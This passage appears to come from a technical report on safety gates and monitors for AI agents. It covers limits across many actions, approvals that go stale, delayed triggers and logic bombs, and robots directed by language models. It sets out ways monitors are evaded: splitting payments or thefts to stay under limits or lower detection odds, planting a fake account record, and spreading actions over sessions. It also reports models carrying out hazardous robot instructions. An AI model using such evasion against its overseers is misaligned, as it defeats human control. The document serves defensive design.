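Independence therefore has to extend to who can reprogram the gate. IEC 61511 treats a safety function as adequately independent only if neither a fault elsewhere nor programming access to the ordinary software could make it fail dangerously. Likewise, no credential an AI agent can obtain should allow changes to the gate. Operators should also investigate any shutdown they can't explain, since it may be the only sign of tampering.

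Stuxnet, malware that attacked uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, shows how false measurements can hide an attack. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes an early version that interfered with the system protecting the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them, so the engineers saw nothing wrong while the machines were under strain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They consider Stuxnet a possible cause, though this type of centrifuge often broke anyway.

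A monitor can apply its rule correctly and still allow a crash if the readings are wrong. If the warehouse truck's sensor reports 10 m to the wall when the real distance is 3 m, the check v²/2b ≤ d can pass a command that leaves too little room to stop. Simple plausibility checks can catch impossible values but not old readings that were once genuine. A better defence is a second sensor of a different type, connected directly to the gate, so that whoever controls the machine can't alter both readings.

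Software gates need trustworthy measurements too. A release gate should run the tests itself rather than read "all tests passed" from a file the agent can edit, because reading that file means relying on the agent's own report.

### Robots that language models control

Language models can now control robot arms directly, but their safety training carries over poorly. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in water. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a physical robot, six models refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they directed the gripper's position. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every time in text and never on the physical robot. Each task had only one wording, and different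 wording might change the exact rates, but an overseer shouldn't count good behaviour in chat as a safeguard.

Gates made of ordinary code did well in several tests. In *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans the work of a team of robots but can't move any of them. A separate program, the orchestrator, checks each step immediately before it runs. The robot must have the requested skill and be in the right state, and the step must be the next one in the approved order. For example, a four-legged robot can't leave until a humanoid has finished loading it.

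Even when the planner had better information about the robots, more than 20% of dispatched steps were invalid. The orchestrator reduced this to zero and blocked every fault the researchers introduced. Liu and colleagues found that a better-informed planner may propose plausible but wrong actions instead of inventing skills. The orchestrator therefore also checks that the plan hasn't replaced the user's destination with another valid one.

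*APEXA* (2026) places five checks, including limits on position and speed, between a language model and the motors of a synchrotron, a research machine that produces intense X-rays. In 200 adversarial tests with a simulated motor controller, no unsafe command got through. If those tests were a random sample, they would show only that the miss rate is probably below 1.5%, which is still level 1. The better reason for confidence is that the checks are fixed code, which somebody can read and test in full.

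A gate can also correct a command instead of rejecting it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, add such a layer to a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. Let h be the clearance between the gripper and an obstacle. The layer chooses the command closest to the model's own that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α sets how fast the gripper may approach at each distance. Their experiments used α(h) = 10h, so a gripper 1 cm from the obstacle can approach at no more than 10 cm per second, and one that is touching it can't move any closer.

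In simulation, the layer raised the share of runs without a collision from 17–19% to 69–78%. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system locates it correctly and captures its full shape. The remaining collisions happened mainly because the system chose the wrong obstacle or misjudged its position or size. Other parts of the arm, which the layer doesn't cover, also hit things occasionally. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) goes further, with machine-checked proofs for a monitor that protects people working beside robots, but these proofs also depend on accurate measurements, and its developers haven't yet tried the monitor on physical robots.

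Some hazards are easier to express as rules than as distances. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn a general rule such as "do not harm humans" into precise constraints specific to the robot's surroundings. Ordinary code then replaces any plan that breaks the constraints. The model that writes the constraints is shielded from the user's instructions, which makes it hard for a user to manipulate it into writing weaker ones.

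Attacks designed to make the robot misbehave produced unsafe plans 92.3% of the time without this guard and 2.3% with it, or 5.2% when the attacker could also inspect the guard's internal workings. The robot still completed all its safe tasks. The guard failed when the model wrote the wrong constraints, and some tests required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. *LabGuard* (2026) similarly turns written laboratory rules into guards, which intervened at a rate of 0.5% or less in simulation.

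*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained model to judge safety at three gates. The first screens the instruction, the second reviews each proposed movement, and the third checks operations such as pouring or opening the gripper just before they happen. Each gate scores safety from the current camera images and blocks anything whose score doesn't exceed a threshold. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, so the researchers switched to a faster type of model that only returns scores.

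Without the gates, six leading models caused or risked harm in 9% to 77% of runs. The gates reduced harm for every model, and four caused none on the physical robot. The physical-robot test had only 13 tasks, too few to establish a low failure rate. All three gates rely on the same cameras and written policy, so all three could miss an object hidden from the cameras.

### What counts as unsafe

Physics makes "unsafe" easier to define for a truck than for an email. Sensors can measure the truck's speed and distance, and a formula can predict what happens next, but no formula can predict the effect of a message about new bank details. The danger from a truck is also the same whoever gave the order. With the brakes in the example, a truck 3 m from a wall at 4 m/s will hit it even if its owner approved the trip.

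This advantage disappears when the danger depends on what an object is. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a path that avoids every collision can still end with a phone in a bowl of water. A gate that measures only shapes and distances would allow that path.

Recognising the object may not be enough either. In 21 of 22 trials on the physical robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed. It still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. Across the models, Sun and colleagues found no mention of pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 runs that followed the instruction to put the can on the burner. Somebody checking the models' text in those runs for bad intent would have found no sign of it, so a gate for such hazards needs its own information about what the objects can do.

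Physical limits also can't show whether a task is worth doing or whether anyone wanted it. The filter in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) caps the radio power that an agent can send to an apparatus for trapping charged atoms, but it doesn't check whether the experiment makes sense. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) considers a robot that an attacker has redirected to a mission that breaks no safety rule. A hospital robot, for instance, could deliver medicine to the wrong ward at a safe speed without hitting anyone. *AuthGuard-R* therefore checks authorisation separately from physical safety, and it rejected every unauthorised action in a small set of live tests.

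## Action splitting: limits that count across many actions

A gate that checks each action separately can apply its rule correctly every time and still allow harm. Suppose the only rule on payments is a limit of $500 each, and an agent makes 40 payments of $490. Every payment obeys the rule, but together they move $19,600. An agent may split actions like this without a hostile motive, just to finish its task. A better classifier wouldn't help much, because no single $490 payment is wrong.

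The usual remedy for action splitting is a cumulative limit, which caps the total of many actions. With a limit of $2,000 a day, an agent can make four payments of $490, for a total of $1,960. A fifth would bring the total to $2,450, so the gate blocks it. But if a company gives each of ten agents its own $2,000 limit, together they can move $19,600 a day. The limit should therefore apply to the bank account, whichever agent is paying.

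A shared limit can still fail if two agents pay at the same moment. After three payments, $530 of the day's limit remains. If two agents check the total at the same time, each will find room for $490, and both will pay. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step, so that the second agent finds only $40 left. If a payment request times out, the money may or may not have moved, so the gate should keep the amount reserved until the bank confirms whether it did.

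### When splitting avoids detection

Splitting can also help against a check that works only some of the time. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching one large theft. A thief could instead commit 20 small ones, each of which looks more ordinary. If the reviewer catches each small theft with probability q, and the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)²⁰

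At q = 1% this comes to 18%, so splitting makes detection less likely. At q = 2% it comes to 33%, so splitting makes detection slightly more likely. The break-even point is where the formula equals 30%:

(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.7, so q = 1 − 0.7^(1/20) ≈ 1.8%

Splitting therefore lowers the chance of detection only if each small theft is at least 17 times harder to catch than the large one.

Catching a thief doesn't recover the money already stolen, however. Suppose the first catch blocks that theft and all later ones. At q = 2%, about 16 of the 20 small thefts succeed on average, taking 81% of the money, while a single large theft takes 70% on average. Splitting therefore takes more money even though it makes the thief more likely to be caught. Measured by money lost, the break-even point is about 3.5% per theft, assuming the company can't reverse the earlier payments.

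The 33% figure assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. But its misses tend to cluster, so twenty nearly identical payments don't give it twenty separate chances. If it has a 2% chance of catching each payment, its chance of catching at least one of the 20 can be anywhere from 2%, if its errors coincide completely, to 40%, if its catches never coincide. An overseer who doesn't know how the errors are related shouldn't count on 33%.

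### What banks learned from cash deposits

US banks have dealt with splitting for decades. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, a threshold that dates from 1972, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Someone who wants to avoid a report can deposit $9,000 several times instead.

In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up the cash transactions they know were made by or for one person in a business day, including those at different branches and cash machines. Deposits of $9,000 on successive days still stay below the reporting threshold, so banks must also file a suspicious activity report when transactions appear designed to avoid it. Splitting transactions for this purpose, known as structuring, is a separate crime in the United States, even if the money was obtained legally.

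Because structuring is itself an offence, prosecutors don't have to prove where the money came from. Similarly, a gate can pause a series of payments just under a limit and send a query, without anyone first working out what the payments are for. But the threat of prosecution has no obvious equivalent for an agent.

A bank can add up a person's small transactions only if it records who made them. GAO found that banks interpret this duty differently. Some record the person behind every cash transaction, one large bank starts at $500, and three other large banks chose not to collect this information below $10,000. To add up small actions, a gate should likewise log each one it allows, along with the agent and the person behind it.

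US financial institutions filed 20.5 million cash reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting system, puts the total for 2025 at more than 28.7 million.

Law enforcement agencies used the main government portal to access only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023, which suggests that the system produces far more reports than investigators can use. This percentage doesn't measure false alarms, because a report of a restaurant's $12,000 deposit is accurate even though the deposit is innocent, and a report that nobody opened may concern a real crime.

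Evidence of what the reports catch comes mostly from the agencies that use them. The IRS, the US tax agency, says that 11.7% of the criminal investigations it opened in the 2025 fiscal year began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind these reports. In 88.6% of those it opened, the main subject was named in at least one filing. The reports therefore seem more useful for building a case against a known suspect than for finding a new one. The IRS also reports a 98% conviction rate in cases that used such filings between 2023 and 2025, but that rate excludes filings that never contributed to a case. The miss rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how much structuring goes unnoticed.

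The threshold has become stricter by accident, because the Treasury never adjusted it for inflation. With that adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that at least 90% of cash reports would have been removed in every year since 2014. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Treasury was considering raising thresholds and taking into account how long a bank has known a customer.

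Lower thresholds can make sense where the risk is higher. In March, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, required some money-service businesses along the southwest border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (*Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements*, 2026). A company could set a low limit for a newly deployed agent and raise it once the agent has a track record.

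### Monitors with memory

A daily limit works because the gate keeps a record of earlier payments. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes what such a gate can and can't enforce. The paper's monitor observes a program's steps one at a time and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. It has a record of the current run so far, but no information about later steps or how other runs might have gone.

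Schneider proved that a monitor like this can enforce only safety properties. These are policies for which every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can repair it. In symbols, if a run σ breaks policy P, then σ has a finite beginning τ such that

P(τρ) is false for every continuation ρ

The daily limit is a safety property, because the fifth payment breaks it whatever the agent does next. "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" isn't one, because the agent might still pay after any delay. "The agent's emails reveal nothing about salaries" isn't one either, because testing it means comparing the emails with those the agent would have sent if the salaries had been different.

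Schneider described these monitors as automata, machines that have a set of states and rules for moving between them. One of his examples, adapted to the invoice agent, has two states:

- **Nothing confidential read.** The gate allows every action. If the agent reads a confidential file, the monitor moves to the other state.
- **Confidential file read.** The gate allows every action except sending a message outside the company. The monitor stays in this state until the run ends.

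Reading the file and sending the message are each acceptable alone, and the monitor needs only one fact about the past to block the combination. A daily limit is also an automaton, with the day's total as its state. When the total is $1,960, it has no rule that allows another $490 payment.

A gate can in principle stop any forbidden action that has been split into smaller ones, provided that someone can define the forbidden total and the gate receives every relevant action and keeps count. A policy can be a safety property and still be unenforceable, because the monitor must also be able to observe and stop the step that would violate the policy.

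### Session budgets and banned combinations

Several recent systems give agents a budget for a whole session, meaning one continuous run on a task. The budget can measure things other than money. For example, the monitor in *Trident* (2026) keeps running totals of two charges, called influence and feedback. If an action would exceed the remaining budget, the monitor returns a notice instead of carrying it out.

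*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six ceilings for a session, including limits on irreversible effects, computing cost and how many times agents can hand work to other agents. A sub-agent inherits what its parent has already used, so delegating a task doesn't reset the count. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent could. The proof covers one line of delegation at a time, so it doesn't rule out ten sub-agents each spending the same remaining $2,000. Preventing that also requires a shared count.

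Muruaga's design also bans combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside. Suppose the gate checks actions one at a time, and the list of banned pairs includes, for every forbidden outcome, at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. Then no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Longer banned sequences cover cases where the agent copies the data elsewhere before sending it.

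Omitting even one pair from the list of banned combinations can greatly weaken the defense. On InjecAgent, a collection of test attacks, the full list reduced the success rate of data theft from 100% to 0%, but with one pair missing, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded. Other attacks needed only one permitted action, so there was no combination to ban, and 60.4% of them succeeded even with the full list.

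Muruaga also tested the design on AgentDojo's simulated tasks by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already complied. The gate blocked every attempt to send data or money out, whereas 75% to 100% of these attempts succeeded without it, depending on the type of work. Completion of legitimate tasks also fell, by 13.9 percentage points when the gate refused every action that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of them.

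In a separate test, attackers who knew the whole design tried 24 ways to reach a forbidden outcome. The gate blocked 23. The one that got through spread its actions over multiple sessions, and each new session starts with an empty history.

### Rules about an agent's history

The same payment can be safe or dangerous depending on what came before it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two banking agents make the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. One pays a supplier whose account number appears in those transactions, while the other pays an account whose number appears only in an email containing hidden instructions.

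A rule can separate the two runs by requiring, for every payee p, that

transfer(p) happens only if known_payee(p) was true at some earlier point

where a known payee is one that has already appeared in the account records. The researchers tested this rule on recorded AgentDojo runs, without running any agents:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
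| Flag a transfer only if the payee is unknown | 70.0% | 24.0% |

These percentages come from only 25 harmless runs. In a larger set of 700 from many models, the history rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. A 24% false-alarm rate is still too high for blocking payments automatically, but it might be acceptable for choosing which payments a person should review.

The history can also be false. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an entry in the account records, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed the check. The attack worked against the monitor without manipulating any model. The researchers then changed the rule to accept a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line no longer worked in any run, and the other results stayed the same. The new rule still fails if an attacker compromises the account system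 that answers the lookup.

History rules can also depend on time. In one of the researchers' examples, the monitor flags the third command to a device within six hours but allows commands spaced further apart. The researchers had to write their own logs to test this rule because none of the three attack collections they used includes timestamps. The collections also contain almost no explicit approvals. The tests therefore show that a monitor can apply such rules, but not how well the rules work on real agents.

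### Adding up small probabilities

Sometimes a gate has to combine probabilities across actions instead of adding up dollars. Suppose an agent tries to send two messages to an outside service, and a classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first refers to a secret project and a 25% chance that the second does. A gate that ignores any estimate below 50% will allow both. But the chance that at least one message refers to the project is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

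*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* keeps the estimates and combines them over the whole run. In its main example, an agent removes confidential details from file A, merges the result with file B and emails it to a supplier. File A has a 90% chance of containing confidential data, file B has a 20% chance, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time. If these are independent, the chance of a leak is

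0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, then 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 27.2%

But the tool might fail on the kind of data that file A contains, and only when file B is clean. The worst-case risk is then 10% + 20% = 30%. A gate that blocks risks of 30% or more would allow the email on the first calculation and block it on the second.

The method finds the highest risk consistent with the estimates, whatever the relationships between them. An exact answer takes too long to compute for large runs, so the gate uses an approximation that can overstate the worst case but never understate it. On command-line tasks with a 50% threshold, the gate blocked every run whose worst-case risk was too high and no others, in about a fifth of a second on average. Applying a threshold to each estimate separately caught 70% of those runs. Assuming independence caught 83%, even with each estimate set to its highest permitted value.

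These results show that the approximation is accurate, but not that it stops real leaks. The researchers generated the probabilities at random, left out complicated runs, and used the exact worst case as the correct answer.

Long runs are a more serious problem because the worst-case risk adds up with each action. If an agent merges 100 files and each has a 1% chance of containing confidential data, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 63% if the files are independent. A gate that uses the worst case would eventually block almost everything. Knowing how the files are related makes the estimate more accurate. If they are all copies of one document, for example, the risk is only 1%.

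### Problems with keeping count

A count works only if the gate can identify which actions belong together. Agents can reuse accounts or instructions that earlier agents left behind, so two sessions that look unrelated may be parts of one task. Even a single agent's actions can be hard to link. If a purchase times out and the agent repeats the request, a shared identifier lets the shop recognise the duplicate, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that the agent may instead change the purchase, split it or switch to another tool, and then the identifiers no longer match. Counting at the account or database that the actions affect avoids much of this difficulty, but not when parts of a task go through different banks or services that share no records.

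Effects of different kinds are also hard to add. Dollar amounts can be summed, but there is no obvious way to add three emails to a deleted file. Muruaga gives each resource a number from 0 to 1 for the damage that an action on it could do, and limits the sum. Somebody has to choose those numbers, and a bad choice could let an agent send thousands of messages that together count no more than one deletion. Separate limits for each kind of effect avoid the need for a common scale, but an agent can then stay just under all of them. A sensible compromise is to keep the separate limits and call in a person when an agent has nearly used up several at once.

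Choosing the period over which the gate counts is also difficult. If the limit resets at midnight, an agent can make four $490 payments at 11:55 p.m. and four more at 12:05 a.m., moving $3,920 in ten minutes. Counting over the previous 24 hours prevents this, but an agent can still pay out $1,960 every day, or $715,400 a year. It can leak data a little at a time in the same way.

A second limit over a longer period helps because legitimate spending rarely reaches the daily maximum every day. A company that normally pays $400 a day could keep the $2,000 daily limit and add a monthly limit of $15,000. The account could then lose at most $180,000 a year to fraud. But one expensive week may block ordinary invoices for the rest of the month, so someone other than the agent needs the authority to raise the limit. Someone should also review accounts that finish just below the limit month after month.

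## Delayed triggers: approvals whose effects come later

A cumulative limit counts effects as they happen, but a gate sometimes has to approve an action weeks before it has any effect, and the facts behind the approval may change in the meantime. The approved item may also be a schedule or a standing permission, so one decision produces many effects, or a program whose effects depend on inputs that don't exist yet.

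### When the facts change after the check

Suppose an agent writes an email containing confidential prices to the buyer at Harlow, a customer. A manager approves it on Friday evening, and the mail system holds it until Monday morning. On Sunday somebody replaces the buyer's address in the contact record with another person's. The email goes to someone the manager never considered, although nobody altered the message and the approval was correct on Friday. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* likewise gives a changed contact as a reason a queued message may no longer be authorised.

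Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that use web browsers. Let s_c be the state of the world at the check, s_u the state when the action runs, and Bind(a, s) the actual target of action a in state s. The approval no longer fits the action if

Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

In the example, a is "send this to Harlow's buyer" on both days, but the address is different.

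A delay of a few seconds can be enough to make an agent's action wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on 14 tasks in which the web page changed while the model was working out its next step. One task was to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the click. All ten agents failed every task in which a value changed or a time limit ran out. Three of them coped with pop-ups and moving buttons because they select an item by its identity on the page instead of its position on the screen.

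Office work has the same weakness. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 of AgentDojo's simulated tasks and found that 56 depended on information the agent had read earlier still being true. An error was therefore possible in those 56 tasks, but the figure doesn't show how often one occurred. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), listed only these two studies of the problem, so the evidence is still limited.

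### Making an approval safe to use later

One remedy is to bind the approval to the exact contents of the action, as Agent Authenticator does for payments. Many products don't do this. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined eight runtimes, the software that runs agents. In four of them, a resumed session, an add-on or the stored history could change what ran after approval. The paper's design blocked substituted and reused actions, which always got through when nothing tied the approval to the action. It did little against floods of approval requests, which still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with a simulated approver.

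The approver also has to see the real action. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a design called the Verifiable Action Card, which builds the approval prompt from the pending action itself and displays it in a part of the browser that the agent can't imitate. Before the action runs, the system compares details such as the recipient and amount with what the person approved.

However, binding can't detect every change. If the approval names only "Harlow's buyer", the email can go to the new address without a new approval. If it names the address itself, nobody can redirect the email, but it may reach a buyer who left Harlow on Saturday. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) therefore ties the approval to both the action and the relevant state of the world, and a change in either cancels it.

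An expiry time limits how much can change before the action runs. How long an approval should last depends on what it relied on. *Approved Too Late* (2026) repeated checks after the same delay in five simulated systems, and between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts changed, depending on the system. An approval based on a ticket price might need to expire in seconds, while one based on a supplier's address could last a day. The gate should also use its own clock, because Li and colleagues found that all three programming agents they tested accepted a time returned by a tool.

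Changes can still happen before the approval expires, so the gate should check again just before the effect. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane and Yerramsetti (2026) replayed 42 scripted cases through a system that makes this second check. The system found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, held 14 of the actions, and compensated for one effect that had already happened. The comparison system was designed never to recheck anything, so the test shows how rechecking works but not how this product compares with others.

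Jiang and colleagues built a second check for browsers that records changes to the page while the model plans and cancels the click if anything relevant has changed. In the agent they modified, the share of test cases that went wrong fell from 100% to 0%, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Adding a warning about page changes to the model's instructions made no measurable difference. The check may cancel clicks unnecessarily, since many pages constantly refresh their advertisements.

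About 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds before. Closing the gap completely requires making the check and the effect one indivisible step. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, make this a requirement, so a second check followed by a separate effect doesn't qualify. In simplified form, an approved action a runs only if

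a is exactly the approved action, the time is before the expiry, the approval is unused, and its conditions still hold

and the system tests all of this, marks the approval as used and produces the effect together. When 32 requests tried to use one approval at the same moment, exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. The test used a small store in memory, so it doesn't show that a bank or mail server could give the same guarantee.

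A database can often accept a change only if the record still has the version number that the approval named. A company that runs both its mail system and its contact list could do something similar for the Harlow email. But an agent clicking on another company's web page can't stop the page from changing. Jiang and colleagues propose a browser feature that would carry out a click only if a stated condition still held.

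Until services offer this, the practical choice is to keep the gap short. Lilienthal and Hong joined pairs of tool calls so that the model no longer had to run between them, which cut the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Even with their other defences added, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%.

### Schedules, standing permissions and memory

Suppose the agent sets up a weekly email that sends the latest sales report to the regional managers. One approval produces 52 emails a year. The later reports do not exist yet when the schedule is approved, and some of the recipients will probably change jobs. Even if the first email is appropriate, a later one may contain information that should not be shared or go to someone who should no longer receive it.

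The gate should therefore treat each run as a new action and check that week's report and recipients. The schedule should have an owner, an end date and a list of permitted recipients. An overseer who retires the agent also has to cancel its schedules, because they may keep running under another account.

Standing permissions work similarly. A mail-forwarding rule is a single change to a settings page, but it can send every future message outside the company. "Don't ask again" turns approval of one command into approval of later ones that nobody has read. Such delayed effects may not be visible at the gate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a tool can schedule a later action without its interface revealing it.

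Something an agent saves to memory can also take effect later. Li and colleagues compared five agent products and found that all of them had persistent memory and at least partial support for scheduled tasks. Suppose the invoice agent saves a note in March that Harlow's invoices don't need a purchase order. Saving the note moves no money, so a payment gate doesn't check it. In June, the agent reads the note in a new session and proposes paying a Harlow invoice that has no purchase order.

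The note could come from an attacker, or it could be a genuine record of one exception that the agent later applied too widely. In either case, the note may influence what the agent proposes, but it shouldn't change what the gate allows. If the gate requires a purchase order and looks it up in the company's own records, it will block the June payment regardless of what the agent remembers.

### Why no gate can predict all code

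A request to send $50 to a named account specifies its whole effect when it reaches the gate, but a program's effects also depend on the input it receives later. Approving the program means approving its effects for every input it will ever receive, including dates, files and messages that don't exist yet.

A gate also cannot always determine the answer by reading the program, however carefully. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

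No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever pay an unapproved account. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text. The program would then pay an unapproved account if the checker answered "never pays", and stop without paying anyone if it answered "pays", so the checker would be wrong in both cases.

The limit applies to any mechanical procedure, so a more capable model wouldn't remove it. But a checker can still be reliable if it is allowed to answer "unknown", and many short programs are easy to prove harmless. A gate that refuses every program it can't prove harmless is safe, though it will also refuse a lot of useful code.

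In everyday work, unknown inputs probably cause more trouble than self-referring programs. An agent might write a nightly job that deletes files older than 90 days from a temporary folder. A reviewer reads it, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Six months later a colleague moves the company's archive into that folder, and the job deletes it overnight.

An approved $50 payment can lose at most $50, but deployed code can do anything that the account running it can do. Writing code is safer than deploying it because a saved file does nothing until something runs it. However, some tools automatically run the tests or settings files they find in a project, so running a file isn't always a separate decision from saving it.

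Testing and staged rollout can miss delayed triggers too. If a program behaves normally until 1 March, no amount of traffic in February will reveal the fault.

### The logic bomb at Eaton

A logic bomb is code that someone plants to do damage when a condition becomes true. Davis Lu was a software developer at an Ohio company from 2007 to 2019. Official announcements don't name the company, but The Record, citing Cleveland.com, identifies it as Eaton Corporation, which makes power management equipment.

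According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, Lu began sabotaging the company's systems in 2018, after a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. He planted code that crashed servers, code that deleted colleagues' profiles, and a "kill switch" that would lock everyone out if the company removed him from its staff directory. When the company disabled his account on 9 September 2019, the kill switch ran and affected thousands of users around the world. The sabotage cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

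That announcement describes a dismissal, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* reports that the company put Lu on leave that day. Both give October 2019 as the end of his employment, which fits better with leave. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison on 21 August.

Prosecutors say the malicious code was in place by 4 August 2019. If that includes the kill switch, it went unnoticed for at least 36 days, and some of the sabotage may have gone unnoticed for much longer. The crashes exposed Lu. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, which summarises the indictment, describes how the company investigated a crash on 4 August, found unauthorised code on a server and then found more.

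PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* adds, based on a court filing, that the code ran under Lu's user ID on a server that only he could access. The kill switch was on the same server. Lu admitted to investigators in October 2019 that he had created the code, but his lawyer said after the verdict that Lu would appeal.

Disabling an account is normally a safe way to remove someone's access, but here it triggered the damage. Shutting down a suspect agent could do the same, so an overseer should allow for this, ideally by disabling the agent's account in a copy of the system first. The investigators were also able to trace a personal user ID. If ten agents share one account, investigators may be able to tell from the log that one of them planted the code, but not which one, so each agent needs its own identity.

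### A logic bomb found in time

An engineer at Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, found a logic bomb before it ran. On 24 October 2008, the company dismissed Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor who worked on its network of almost 5,000 servers. He kept full access until at least 10 p.m. that day, according to an FBI affidavit that CRN's *Fannie Mae Servers Targeted By Logic Bomb* cites.

That day Makwana planted a script inside a routine program. The script would have spread through the network on 31 January 2009 and destroyed all the data (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison*, 2010). A senior engineer found it five days later, on 29 October, 94 days before it was due to run. A judge later sentenced Makwana to 41 months in prison.

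The delay hid the script, but it also gave the company more than three months to find it. Removing Makwana's access before telling him he was dismissed would probably have prevented the attack, but at Eaton the code was already in place. Both cases became public because somebody found the code, so we can't infer from them how often logic bombs go unnoticed.

### Defences, from strongest to weakest

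The most reliable defence is to avoid approving code when a declarative change would do. A declarative change states the desired result in a fixed vocabulary, such as "keep temporary files for 90 days", and software the company already trusts carries it out. The gate can then require a minimum period and exclude the archive without having to predict the change's effects. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* argues more generally that a machine can check controls against a policy if both are written in a suitably restricted logical language. However, a fixed vocabulary can't express every useful task, and some settings files can themselves contain code.

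If the task does need code, the next best defence is to gate the program's later effects as well. Suppose the invoice agent writes a program that pays recurring bills every night. If each payment goes through the ordinary payment gate, the gate can check the actual payee against the approved list and count the actual amount towards the account's daily limit. Whoever approves the program then doesn't have to predict its behaviour.

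This restores the chokepoint only if whatever acts later is also behind a gate. If the program runs on a finance server that holds its own bank login, its payments never reach the gate on the agent's payment tool. Approving the program then amounts to approving every payment that the login allows. The same question arises for anything the agent leaves behind:

| What the agent leaves | What acts later | Where the later gate belongs |
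|---|---|---|
| A scheduled payment | The bank's scheduler | At the bank, on the day of the payment |
| A nightly program | The server that runs it | At each service the program uses, with the credentials kept off the server |
| A mail-forwarding rule | The mail server | On all outgoing mail, including automatic messages |
| A note in memory | A later session of the agent | On that session's tool calls, under rules the note can't change |
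| Code released to customers | The customers' machines | Outside the company's control, so the last check comes before release |

A delayed action may itself set up later ones, as when a nightly program creates a new schedule. Creating a schedule, a forwarding rule or a standing permission should therefore count as a separate effect and pass a gate, whichever program does it.

Some damage happens where a gate is hard to place, such as inside a database that the program has to edit. Giving the program few permissions limits this damage. A reporting program that can only read sales figures can't lock anyone out of the company's systems, whatever its code contains. Each program should have its own account, with credentials that expire unless someone renews them, so that a forgotten job eventually stops. Restricting permissions doesn't help when the program's job requires the same kind of act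 that would cause the harm, such as deleting old files.

Staged rollout is weaker because it catches only faults that appear early. Testers can also run the new version in a copy of the system with the clock set forward, or with the account of the version's author disabled. This finds only the triggers that testers think to try, and there are far too many possible conditions to try them all.

Regular review of stored items comes last because it depends on people noticing a problem in code or text that may look ordinary. It is still worth doing because it can find items that predate the other defences. Software can first compare the current schedules, forwarding rules, standing permissions and memory notes with the approved list, so a person only has to examine the differences. Each memory note should include its date and source so that, if a document turns out to contain hidden instructions,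 the reviewer can remove every note that came from it.

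## Side channels: information that leaves without being checked

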